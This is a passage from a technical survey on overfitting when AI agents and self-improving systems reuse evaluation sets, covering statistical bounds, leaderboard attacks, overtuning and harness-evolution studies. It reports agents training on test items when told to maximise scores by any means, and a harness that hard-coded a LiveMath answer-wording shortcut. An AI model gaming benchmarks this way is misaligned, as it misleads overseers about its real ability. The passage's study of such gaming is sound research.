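A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose k versions of a system have the same population score and every pair has similarity η. On n tasks, two versions' measured scores can differ only because of tasks that one solves and the other does not, so the difference has variance (1 − η)/n. Half of this belongs to each version. The rest of a version's luck is common to all of them and cannot affect which one comes out on top. The best version therefore leads the average by about

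κ(k) · √( (1 − η) / (2n) )

where κ(k) is again the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. For 100 versions and 1,000 tasks, this gives:

| Similarity | Lead of the luckiest version |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (coin-flipping) | 4.0 points |
| 0.85 | 2.2 points |
| 0.975 | 0.9 points |

Mania and colleagues use the same idea to prove a guarantee. The ordinary union bound adds up each model's chance of a misleading score, but these events overlap heavily when the models are similar. If one model's score is accurate, a similar model's score can be far off only if most of their disagreements go in the same direction. For 50,000 test images and models with 75.6 percent accuracy, the ordinary bound allows 257,397 models before the chance that any score is off by more than 1 percentage point exceeds 5 percent. With a similarity of 0.85, the refined bound allows about four times as many. If some images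 are easy for every model and errors on the others are independent, the number rises to about 100 million.

These figures are for models fixed in advance. When models are chosen adaptively, the bound must again cover every model an analyst might have submitted. Mania and colleagues prove that the worst-case error falls from order √(k/n) to order √(√k/n) if all of these models resemble members of a small enough representative set. They did not establish that real research meets this condition, but they found that 20 designs from an automated neural network search had an average similarity of 97.5 percent, compared with about 94 percent if their errors had been independent at the same accuracy.

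For a self-improving system, similarity between each candidate and its incumbent isn't enough to prevent adaptive overfitting. In the earlier example of a participant who flips two labels at a time, successive lists of 1,000 labels have a similarity of 0.998, yet the displayed score rises by 25 points with no true gain. The first and last versions are far less alike than neighbouring ones. Similarity also limits real gains, since an edit that changes the outcome of 2 percent of tasks can improve the score by at most 2 points.

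### More classes leave less to exploit

ImageNet's 1,000 classes may also have helped limit overfitting. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) studied how much accuracy an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels can gain on a test set with m classes.

With m equally likely classes, a random guess is right with probability 1/m, so the score of n random guesses has a standard deviation of

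√( (1/m)(1 − 1/m) / n )

On 50,000 images, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points with two classes but only 0.014 points with 1,000. The attack on leaderboards combines many small chance advantages, and these are smaller when there are more classes.

Feldman and colleagues proved that after k submissions, ignoring logarithms, the excess over random guessing is at most of the order of the larger of

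√( k/(mn) ) and k/n

Their own efficient attack fell short of this limit. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) closed the gap. For a single submission, its attack labels every item "1". If the score is at least 1/m, it keeps these labels, and otherwise it labels every item "2". With more submissions, it does something similar for separate groups of items. When the first term is larger, the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting therefore grows in proportion to the number of classes.

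On ImageNet, however, the first term is larger only up to about n/m = 50 submissions. After 5,000 submissions, k/n is 0.10, compared with √(k/n) = 0.32 for two classes. The protection from having more classes is therefore closer to threefold than to the thirtyfold expected from √m.

Real developers also start with much more than random guesses. Feldman and colleagues attacked the ImageNet test set with 5,200 queries, using a classifier that was already 75.1 percent accurate. Starting from its predictions added 0.42 points. Concentrating on the 10,000 images where it was least certain added 1.44. When they also restricted each choice to the classifier's two most likely labels out of 1,000, the score rose by 3.0 points. A proposer built on a strong language model may similarly be able to narrow many tasks to a few plausible answers.

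### Analysts who forget or anchor

Worst-case attacks also require the analyst to remember every earlier result. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) studies more realistic analysts, who gradually forget old results or anchor on early ones. It uses ideas from control theory to describe how strongly an analyst forgets or anchors, and derives error bounds that fall between those for candidates fixed in advance and those for an unrestricted attacker. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, fits this description in various settings, which may help explain why it overfits less than its constant use of feedback would suggest.

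The three-step attack on 1,000 yes-or-no labels illustrates the effect of forgetting. Suppose the attacker gives the latest list a weight of 1 in the final vote, the one before it a weight of λ, the one before that λ², and so on. Each list is right on any item with probability 1/2 + δ, where δ is about 1.3 points. However many lists there are, the vote is right with a probability of no more than about

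Φ( 2δ · √( (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) ) )

For λ = 0.9, this is 54 percent. An attacker with a perfect memory reaches 79 percent after 1,000 submissions. Anchoring has the same effect in this example, because it only reverses the order of the weights.

A self-improving system may lose much less information over time than a human analyst. Its log can store every score, and the incumbent retains every accepted change, including those no longer in the proposer's memory.

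### Overtuning in automated search

Hyperparameter optimisation is closer to self-improvement than most benchmark research is. A program tries many settings of a learning algorithm, such as different learning rates, scores each on validation data, and keeps the best. The validation data serve as the evaluation set and are often scarce.

Cawley and Talbot warned in 2010 that a noisy selection criterion can itself be overfitted. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reports that in Cawley and Talbot's experiments on synthetic data, validation scores improved while test performance got worse. The evidence on real data was more limited.

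Schneider and colleagues call this overtuning and measure it by comparing the current incumbent with earlier ones:

overtuning = (true error of the current incumbent) − (lowest true error of any incumbent so far)

Relative overtuning is overtuning divided by the largest true improvement that any incumbent has made over the starting configuration. Suppose the starting configuration has a true error of 20 percent, a later incumbent reaches 15, and the final one has 17. The search has lost 2 of the 5 points it had gained, so relative overtuning is 0.4. If the final incumbent has an error of 21 percent, relative overtuning is 1.2, and it would have been better not to search. The optimism gap measures how much better the validation score is than the true performance, and even a large gap is harmless if the validation scores still rank the configurations correctly.

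They reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, with these results:

| Relative overtuning | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | about 60% |
| Less than 0.1, including none | 70% |
| More than 1 (severe) | 10% |

Overtuning varied widely between collections. One showed almost none, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15 percent had severe overtuning. The figures exclude the 38.5 percent of runs in which no incumbent truly improved on the start by at least 0.001, because dividing by such a small improvement makes the ratio meaningless. Those runs resemble the late rounds of a self-improving loop, when few real improvements remain.

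One of the collections systematically varied the conditions across 14,400 runs of 500 configurations each. In Schneider and colleagues' statistical model of these runs, the odds of any overtuning more than doubled over roughly the first 380 configurations and then levelled off. The odds were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many splits of the data, lowered the odds by almost 40 percent compared with a single validation set.

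Comparing random search with Bayesian optimisation gives some evidence about adaptivity, because random search ignores earlier scores when it chooses a configuration, while Bayesian optimisation uses them to predict which one will do well. Two Bayesian methods had 9 and 21 percent higher odds of some overtuning than random search, but when overtuning occurred, it was typically about a quarter smaller. One of them also found configurations that were significantly closer to the best in the run. So using past scores did not make the outcome worse on balance, at least over 250 configurations. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schröder and others on 64 data sets, in which Bayesian optimisation also had slightly better test performance but a larger optimism gap. In that study, larger validation sets reduced the part of the gap that comes from selecting the best-scoring configuration,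 but the part that comes from adapting to the scores could persist.

Giving each configuration a new random split of the data slightly increased overtuning overall. But with a single validation set and one common measure of ranking quality, it lowered the odds of overtuning by 23 percent and led to better configurations, although the optimism gap grew by 5.5 points. A likely reason is that configurations are no longer all scored on the same split. The winner's score is more inflated because it can come partly from a favorable split, but one misleading split cannot distort the whole search.

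### From human researchers to automated proposers

A self-improving system can make fewer queries per test item than a Kaggle contest. A run that tests 200 candidates on 100 tasks makes two queries per task, while Kaggle's speech contest had more than seven per public item. But the Kaggle submissions came from many teams, and each team learned mainly from its own results. An automated proposer can combine all the results of a run, as the attacks do.

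An agent's instructions also affect how much it overfits. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI research agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, the agents overfitted badly. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on separate data. Human researchers usually have reasons to avoid this, because colleagues will try their methods on other problems, but a loop that rewards only the measured score gives an agent no such reason.

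The results of Recht and colleagues' experiment would be harder to interpret if it were repeated with language models, because a model may have seen a benchmark's tasks and answers during training (contamination). A lower score on newly written tasks could come from contamination, a changed distribution or adaptive reuse. A random split, as on Kaggle, would isolate the effect of reuse. Developers would tune on one half of the tasks and never look at scores on the other. Contamination would raise scores on both halves about equally if both had been equally available as training data, so a growing difference between them would come from reuse.

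## Research agents whose strategies fit in a few words

Bertran and colleagues let AI research agents reuse one evaluation set on each of eight machine-learning tasks and looked for overfitting. They also tested one explanation for why reuse often does little harm, which is that successful strategies have short descriptions. A strategy that exploits the noise in 5,000 test items has to contain information about those items, and a description of a few words can't contain much of it.

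### Counting the bits in a strategy

Suppose that every strategy a developer might settle on has a description of b bits, and that a fixed procedure turns the description into a model without using the evaluation set. At most 2^b different models can then result. By the same argument as for the Ladder, all of these models count as fixed in advance, however the developer searched. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound over 2^b candidates give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

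|measured score − population score| ≤ √( (b · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

This bound depends on the length of the description, not on the number of models the developer tried, and that length must be small compared with the number of tasks n. At 95 percent confidence and with an allowed error of 5 points, 5,000 tasks allow a description of about 31 bits, and 1,000 tasks allow about 2 bits. With 100 tasks, the bound is already 14 points for a single model fixed in advance.

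This bound is hard to apply to a modern neural network because the obvious descriptions of the network are far too long. A network has millions of parameters, and the code that trains it depends on large libraries.

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) counted only what an expert referee would need to reproduce the result with the public training data. The referee trains from new random parameters, so the description can omit the parameters, provided the recipe works for most random starts.

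The count depends on what the referee already knows. Arora and Zhang's referee knows everything that was known when the test set appeared and nothing discovered since. For ImageNet's 2012 test set, the description can mention momentum, an older training technique, by name, but it has to define batch normalization, a later technique that rescales the signals inside a network. Researchers may have adopted batch normalization because it raised scores on ImageNet. Its definition takes about 100 bits when written as a small graph of arithmetic operations.

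Their main example is ResNet-152, a well-known network with a top-5 error of 4.49 percent on 50,000 ImageNet images. (In a top-5 error, the correct label is not among the network's five best guesses.) They estimated the length of its description at 426 to 1,032 bits. The lowest figure counts English text at one bit per character instead of ten bits per word, and assumes that the referee knows the recipe of the earlier network AlexNet. Their version of the bound also takes into account that scores vary less when errors are rare. It limits the population error to the value p that solves

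p = test error + √( 2 ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (b + log₂(C/δ)) / n )

where C is the longest description allowed, in this case 5,000 bits. The limit is 7.4 percent for the shortest description and 9.5 percent for the longest. For the longest, Hoeffding's inequality would give 13 percent.

These are useful limits for a benchmark that tens of thousands of papers have used. In a blog post on the method, *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Arora and Zhang warn that other ways of counting bits could add a point or two.

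### Handing a strategy to a fresh agent

Arora and Zhang had to imagine their referee. Bertran and colleagues could build one, because a newly started language model has no access to earlier runs. They call this test output compression:

1. An explorer agent repeatedly edits a training script, trains a model and receives its score on the evaluation set.
2. Whenever the score sets a new record, a compressor agent reads the explorer's logs and best script and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).
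3. A reproducer agent receives only this description and the training data. It writes its own script and trains a model, without tuning.
4. The researchers score the reproducer's model on the evaluation set and compare it with the explorer's.

Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, played every role. The tasks included predicting incomes from census data, classifying images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and training a small language model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The evaluation sets other than WikiText's had 5,000 to 50,000 items, and each task had an audit set the same size as its evaluation set.

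A typical description for SST-2, a set of movie reviews labelled positive or negative, specifies a pretrained language model, an optimiser, a learning rate and a batch size. For WikiText, the compressor used a shorthand in which "12L 768" means twelve layers of width 768.

Scores on the evaluation and audit sets stayed close on all eight tasks. With 32-token descriptions, the reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints, where each checkpoint is a new record. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Descriptions of 64 tokens did no better.

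This count overstates how much the descriptions contributed. A match means that the explorer's score was at most 5 percent better than the reproducer's in relative terms, and on some tasks a sensible default model is good enough for that. With a blank description, reproducers averaged 79.2 percent on the census task and 91.1 percent on SST-2. The best models from the one-bit experiment described below reached 81.9 and 94.3 percent, only about 3.5 percent better in relative terms. On the four other tasks where Bertran and colleagues tried blank descriptions, the reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first checkpoint. So roughly 12 of the 38 matches would probably have occurred without any information from the explorer.

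The synthetic gene-expression task gives better evidence. Accuracy averaged 61.8 percent with blank descriptions, compared with 74.9 percent for the best model from the one-bit experiment. Descriptions of 32 tokens were enough to match the explorer at all four checkpoints.

On WikiText, Bertran and colleagues also shortened one description from 64 tokens to 4, with five reproducers at each length. The explorer's model differed from the defaults in about 30 ways, but performance held up with descriptions as short as 16 tokens. It dropped sharply at 8 tokens, when the description no longer included the batch size and two details of the architecture.

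Even a 32-token description is too long for a strong guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound allows an error of about 20 percentage points on 5,000 evaluation items and about 6 on 50,000. The bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although a description built from standard terms contains much less information than a random string. Bertran and colleagues suggest measuring that information with a language model, but leave open how to do so.

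The bound also covers only the reproducer's model. The explorer's model may include details that fit the evaluation set but don't appear in the description. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to deploy the reproducer's model.

### One bit per submission

Input compression limits what the explorer learns during the search. After each submission, it receives a single bit indicating whether the model beat the best so far. The original Ladder displays a rounded score after each clear improvement, while this version never reveals a score and requires no minimum gain. It instead allows at most seven improvements, and the search ends at the seventh or after 50 submissions, whichever comes first.

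Suppose submissions 1, 4 and 9 are improvements, where the first always counts as one. If we fix the training data and the agent's random choices, each new submission depends only on the replies so far, so the positions 4 and 9 determine which model is the third improvement. Someone could replay the agent with invented replies for every possible pair of positions and list every model that could become the third improvement, without using the evaluation set. With 50 submissions, there are at most 49 · 48 / 2 = 1,176 such models.

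In general, with T submissions, the j-th improvement is one of at most

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

models, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Dividing the failure probability δ equally among the K allowed improvements gives a half-width of

ε_j = √( ln(2 · N_j · K / δ) / (2n) )

For T = 50, K = 7 and 95 percent confidence, the half-widths are:

| Improvement | Possible models | With 5,000 items | With 100 items |
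|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 points | 17 points |
| Third | 1,176 | 3.6 points | 25 points |
| Fifth | 211,876 | 4.2 points | 30 points |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 33 points |

The intervals hold for all improvements at once, provided the developer sets both limits before the run. Without the limit of seven, there would be 2^49 possible sequences of replies, and the half-width with 5,000 items would be 6.1 points. A later section describes an error budget, based on similar counting, for a benchmark reused over 200 rounds.

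When accuracy is far from 50 percent, a sharper inequality gives narrower intervals, multiplying their width by about √(4p(1 − p)), where p is the measured accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where p was 94 percent, it reduced the final interval from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. Across the five classification tasks, half-widths ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The evaluation and audit scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, always within the interval.

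On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the audit set as explorers with full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues ran each condition three times per task. They suggest that the agents mostly choose between strategies that differ enough for a single bit to distinguish them. The agents may also have set aside some training data and scored their models on it, which would give them numerical feedback without weakening the bound.

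A positive reply is weak evidence of a real gain, because fifty equally good models with independent noise in their scores would produce about 4.5 positive replies on average. The method certifies progress only when the intervals of two checkpoints do not overlap, so with 5,000 items it cannot confirm a one-point gain.

### Agents that trained on the test items

If gains come from peculiarities of the evaluation items, they should not carry over through a short description of the strategy. Bertran and colleagues checked this in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which explorers had direct access to the evaluation data and overfitted at 38 of 102 checkpoints. They also made several tasks easier to overfit. For CIFAR-10, they cut the evaluation set from 5,000 images to 200 and added 10 percent label noise to the training and evaluation data.

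The explorers trained directly on the evaluation items, either by fine-tuning a finished model on them or by mixing them into the training data. Reproducers then received descriptions of up to 128 tokens. The test flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's evaluation score was more than 5 percent better than the reproducer's. It flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

The perfect detection rate is largely due to the design. A reproducer had no evaluation items to train on, so its score tended to follow the explorer's audit score. If the two scores were equal, any checkpoint that met the definition of overfitted, which required more than 10 percent overfitting, would also exceed the 5 percent threshold for detection. Overfitting between 5 and 10 percent would count as a false alarm, so some of the six false alarms may reflect real but milder overfitting.

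Training on the test items is much cruder than adaptive overfitting through scores, where each accepted change may fit only a little noise. The experiment does not show whether compression can detect that slower process, because the ordinary runs had too little overfitting to test it. Compression could still be a useful check when collecting a new test set may be impossible. Arora and Zhang give rare events and stock prices as examples.

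### Similar results with Gemini agents

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence from another model family, Google's Gemini. The researchers ran Gemini-based agents on 30 past Kaggle contests for 72 hours each. They reserved 10 percent of the labelled data to score candidates during the search and another 10 percent to choose the final submission. Performance on the separate test data kept improving throughout the run. Choosing the final submission with the reused search data instead of the unseen data made only a marginal difference.

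Agents did worse when they split the data themselves and reported their own scores. Their average percentile rank against human competitors was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the fixed, hidden evaluation data, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

Earlier researchers had blamed this stagnation on overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute it to evaluation noise, such as lucky splits. They also found bugs that produced perfect scores regardless of the data. Their protocol fixed the splits, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents at the same time, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. They do not rule out that true overfitting will become a problem when agents have more computing power.

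### Knowledge that bypasses the bottleneck

Both of Bertran and colleagues' bounds require that information about the evaluation set reach the model only through the description or the one-bit replies. This condition would fail if Claude Opus had memorised test items during its own training. Bertran and colleagues point out that the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and that very short descriptions failed. For ImageNet, they also banned pretrained networks. These facts make it unlikely that the agents simply recalled the best strategies, but they don't exclude partial memorisation. Bertran and colleagues recommend repeating the tests on data collected after the language model's training.

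Claude Opus also has far more background knowledge than Arora and Zhang's referee. Its training presumably covered years of research that tuned methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a description written for it can name batch normalization without defining it. A strategy with a short description may therefore still include overfitting inherited from earlier research. The audit scores reveal only overfitting that arose during the run, because on most tasks the evaluation and audit sets were random halves of the same public data.

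Developers usually test self-improving systems on far fewer items than these experiments used. To reduce the one-bit method's half-width for a seventh improvement to 5 points, a developer would need about 4,400 tasks, or somewhat fewer with the sharper inequality.

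## Agents that rewrite their own code, checked on unseen tasks

Bertran and colleagues' agents edited a training script and scored most results on thousands of items. Other agents edit themselves, and their developers usually score each new version on a few dozen tasks. These agents change only their harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a fixed language model.

### How self-modifying agents choose what to build on

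The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent that edits its own code. The system adds working variants to an archive instead of replacing the current agent. In each round it draws a parent at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the system to DGM-Hyperagents, in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes.

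*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared the system it introduced with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025. SICA also grows a tree of versions and favours high scorers, and it immediately tests each new version on a batch of tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead runs one task at a time and decides after each run whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one.

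| System | Search tasks | Tasks per version | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot (programming exercises) | 10, then 50 more if the first result is good enough | 80 rounds |
| DGM-Hyperagents | Polyglot | the same | 80 rounds |
| DGM-Hyperagents | predicting which papers a conference accepted | 10, then up to 100 in total | 100 rounds |
| SICA, as rerun | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | probably all 60 | about 6 versions before repeated errors |
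| Huxley-Gödel Machine | the same 60 tasks | about 15 on average | about 55 versions |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified | about 36 on average | about 220 versions |

The version counts for SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine are estimates. SICA failed after 360 task runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had two budgets, 800 and 8,000 task runs. It adds an agent whenever N^0.6 is at least its current number of agents, where N is the number of task runs so far.

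All four systems keep an archive, but the system in Zhu and Chen (2026), *Toward Self-Evolving Data Agents for Autonomous Data Analysis*, kept only one current version. That system, which answers questions about data files, accepted a new harness if its score on 50 tasks matched or beat the best so far.

### A lucky score in an archive

If the system keeps only one current version, a version that gets a lucky score is hard to replace, and all new candidates descend from it. Keeping an archive reduces this problem because other versions can also produce children, though the lucky version still produces more than its share.

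Suppose ten versions each truly solve 40 percent of tasks, but one of them scores 50 by luck. In a simplified form of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, a version's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. Before any version has children, the lucky one has a 12 percent chance instead of 10. After its first child, its chance falls to 6.5 percent. If a new version truly solves 45 percent of tasks and scores 45, a greedy gate would reject it for scoring below the lucky version, but the archive keeps it as a possible parent.

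Luck matters again at the end of the run, when the developer chooses which version to use. The larger the archive, the more likely it is that some version scores well by luck. By the earlier formula for similar models, if 80 equally good versions have a similarity of 0.85, the luckiest scores about 9 points above their average on 50 tasks.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces the effect of luck in two ways. It chooses parents by the combined success rate of an agent and all its descendants. If an agent solves 8 of 10 tasks by luck and its descendants solve 40 of 100, the combined rate is 44 percent. For the final choice, it computes a probability distribution for each agent's true success rate and picks the agent with the highest 1st percentile. An agent with 9 successes in 10 runs has a 1st percentile of about 53 percent, while one with 40 in 50 has about 64 percent, so it picks the second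 agent, which has been tested more.

Neither feature removes the sampling noise that comes from using a fixed task set. Descendant agents inherit code that happens to suit those tasks and are then tested on the same tasks.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran DGM-Hyperagents without an archive, and it made little progress. But in that version each new agent replaced its predecessor whatever its score, so the experiment removed selection along with the archive and does not show how an archive compares with a greedy gate. A later section describes a controlled comparison that imitates several of these selection rules.

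### Gains beyond the search tasks

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on its 50 Polyglot search tasks, a gain of 24.0 points. On the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used, it improved from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain of 16.5 points. Luck in the final choice could explain the 7.5-point difference, since it had at least as large an effect in the example with 80 equal versions. For DGM-Hyperagents, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report median gains over five runs of 20.0 points on the search tasks and 18.3 points on the full benchmark. The full benchmark includes the search tasks, so it is not a clean audit set.

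Their two other experiments used separate test tasks. In predicting paper acceptances, median test accuracy rose from 0 to 71 percent, but the first agent scored 0 only because it did not answer in the required format. A published reviewing agent is a more useful comparison. It reached 63 percent, which is within the new agents' 95 percent interval of 59 to 75.

In the other experiment, agents designed reward functions during the search to train a simulated robot to walk, and in the test they had to design one that made it raise its body as high as possible. The median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a reward that directly measured height. This is good evidence that the agents learned something more general than how to reward walking.

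In their largest run, Wang, Piękos and colleagues raised an agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They then tested the first and last agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, 93 of which are also in Verified. On the 207 unseen tasks, the first agent scored 34.8 percent and the last scored 40.1 percent, a gain of 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 on the tasks used in the search.

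The published percentages imply a gain of only about 4.3 points on the 93 shared tasks. If the agent had mainly learned the answers to individual search tasks, it should have gained more on the shared tasks than on the unseen ones. But the evidence is modest, because the 5.3-point gain on the unseen tasks is a net gain of 11 tasks. If outcomes changed on a fifth of the 207 unseen tasks, the exact sign test would give a probability of about 0.06. The unseen tasks were also harder for the original agent, which could explain the smaller gain without any overfitting.

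### Sixteen searches with Meta-Harness

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares search and test gains more broadly, applying three methods of improving harnesses to 11 language models. The most extensive experiments used Meta-Harness on 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Meta-Harness has a proposer model read the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and write new ones, then selects the harness with the highest search score. The proposer was Claude Opus 4.8, and most of the models that attempted the tasks were much smaller.

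The benchmarks were ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulator), LiveMath (multiple-choice questions on research-level mathematics), CREATE (a test of creative associations, scored in open-ended units) and SWE-bench Verified:

| Benchmark | Search / validation / test tasks | Search gain for each model | Models that got worse on the test tasks | Average effect of validation selection on test scores |
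|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 50 / 36 / 120 | 100, 100, 64, 60 and 38 points | 1 of 5 | +8.0 points |
| LiveMath | 35 / 18 / 124 | 77, 51, 40, 29 and 20 points | 2 of 5 | +0.8 points |
| CREATE | 120 / 80 / 561 | 37.9 and 7.5 units | none of 2 | −0.4 units |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48 / 24 / 50 | 33, 27, 13 and 8 points | 2 of 4 | +8.5 points |

Five of the 16 searches produced a harness that did worse than the original on unseen tasks, despite search gains of 8 to 38 points. Across all three methods, excluding ALFWorld, the test gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in 8.

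The last column shows the results when Ding and colleagues picked the final harness by its score on separate validation tasks. This raised the test score in 10 of the 16 cases and lowered it in 6. In 14 cases, the test gain was still smaller than the gain measured during the search. The winner's curse inflates the search gain, so this gap alone does not show that validation failed. The validation sets were also small, with as few as 18 tasks, and the proposer received each harness's average validation score during the search.

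The effects of validation differ between benchmarks, and the differences hint at the causes. On SWE-bench Verified, the two harnesses that got worse contained no detectable shortcut and used no extra computation. Their search gains were only four and six tasks out of 48, so they may well have won by luck. Ding and colleagues found these gains statistically significant, but their test compares the winner with the original without accounting for its selection from many candidates. Fresh validation tasks help against this kind of luck.

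In ALFWorld, the search covered three of the six types of household task, while the validation set covered all six, so validation could favour harnesses that worked on more types of task. In LiveMath, all three sets shared a flaw that the harnesses exploited, and validation made almost no difference.

### Test tasks that share a shortcut

In 21 of the 35 LiveMath search questions, one answer choice states that another option is correct but that a stronger result holds, and this choice was always the right answer. All three methods found the pattern. In one Meta-Harness run, the code searched for that wording and returned the matching choice without calling the language model.

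The same choice appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is always correct there too. For the smallest model, the evolved harness answered all 53 correctly, but only 22 of the other 71. The harness's 60 percent test accuracy is therefore weak evidence of mathematical reasoning. Someone who looked only at the test score would see a real improvement on unseen questions.

The population score on LiveMath did rise, because the shortcut works on any question from the same source. The problem is narrow coverage, since LiveMath contains a regularity that other mathematics questions lack. The shortcut alone also answers 60 percent of the search questions but 43 percent of the test questions, because sampling noise made the pattern more common in the search set.

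On ALFWorld, held-out tasks can mislead in a different way. For the smallest model, the proposer replaced a 66-line harness with 503 lines of fixed rules, such as where to look for a mug and which appliance cools food. The new harness never called the language model, yet it succeeded in all 50 search games and in 93.3 percent of the test games, even though the test included a new room and three new types of task.

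Luck on 50 games can't explain that result. Ding and colleagues suggest that the proposer had already learned about ALFWorld, a well-known benchmark, in training, so it could write rules for situations that never came up during the search. The gain is real within ALFWorld, but it came from what a stronger model had already learned, and it may disappear if the simulator's objects or wording change.

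To separate such causes, Ding and colleagues construct two additional harnesses. One is the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts disabled. The other is the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, for example by taking a majority vote over several attempts. The search gain then splits into three parts:

shortcuts = evolved score − evolved score with shortcuts disabled

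extra computation = original score with matched computation − original score

remainder = evolved score with shortcuts disabled − original score with matched computation

In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54 percent of the gain and extra computation for 14 percent. Extra computation was important in CREATE, where one evolved harness called the model 20 times per item. Giving the original harness a matching budget reproduced 49 percent of the gain.

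The remaining 32 percent is an upper limit on general improvement, because it includes selection luck and may include undetected shortcuts. An AI agent identifies the shortcuts and a human reviewer checks them, so the split depends partly on judgement. A rule about where mugs usually are counts as a shortcut if the aim is a better general agent, though it is useful to an agent that will only ever work in ALFWorld.

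### A search that found little to transfer

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested another of the three methods, Agentic Harness Engineering, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They let Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each improve its own harness, so no stronger model could supply knowledge that the model being tested lacked.

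The search used 45 tasks, validation used 10 and the test used 34. The test score changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points for the three models, an average of about zero. With two runs per task, each of the 68 test runs counts for about 1.5 points, so a real gain or loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues interpret the result as severe overfitting, but the data fit a simpler explanation at least as well: the search found little improvement. In a separate experiment that used all 89 tasks for both search and evaluation, the average score rose by only 2.1 points, from 67.6 to 69.7 percent. They do not report the search gains for the split experiment, so the size of any optimism gap there is unknown.

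The models made five independent attempts at each task, without access to its tests, and chose the one they judged best. This raised the average from 68.2 to 72.3 percent, while five rounds of harness evolution lowered it to 67.4. On this benchmark, using computation for repeated attempts at a task worked better than using it to rewrite the harness.

Rewriting the harness did help in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could rewrite its harness separately for each game and 43.3 when it could only refine its play. The aim was to do well at each game, so adapting to that game is not overfitting. The experiment does not show whether a harness written for one game would help in another.

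### Research agents on MLE-bench

On MLE-bench, an agent develops a solution to a past Kaggle contest and chooses its final submission by validation score. The gap between validation and test results therefore applies only to the solution for that contest and doesn't show whether changes to the agent's own code would carry over to other contests.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how much their agents lost through imperfect selection by comparing the submission each agent chose with the one that had the best test score. The difference was about 4 percentile points on the human leaderboard after 24 hours and slightly smaller after 72 hours. They cite an earlier study by Toledo and others, in which choosing by test score would have raised the share of contests with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The two results are in different units, so they can't be compared to find how much the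 loss has shrunk.

Both figures overstate the loss, because the winner's curse also inflates the best test score. For the same reason, success in any one of several attempts is a poor guide to what an agent can deliver. In *MLE-bench*, OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview won a medal in 16.9 percent of contests with one attempt and in 34.1 percent with the best of eight attempts.

Test scores have since risen a great deal. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 57 of the 75 contests, or 76.0 percent, with 48 hours per contest. That is 5.3 points above the next system in its comparison, but it comes from one run and has a standard error of about 5 points. The result indicates that a long search can still produce good test results, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues also found, but it does not measure a validation-to-test gap.

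One of their experiments helps separate the benefit of search from what the underlying model already knows. They had eight agents write solutions from scratch, with no memory of earlier attempts, and submitted the solution with the best validation score. After 72 hours, these agents reached an average percentile rank of 65.2 on the test data, while agents that built on earlier solutions reached 76.0. The model's knowledge and its work within single attempts were therefore enough for most of the performance, and building on scored solutions added about 11 points.

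### Experiments that can separate the causes

A search gain can exceed the test gain for several reasons, and each calls for its own comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Lucky runs | Run the old and new versions again on the same search tasks |
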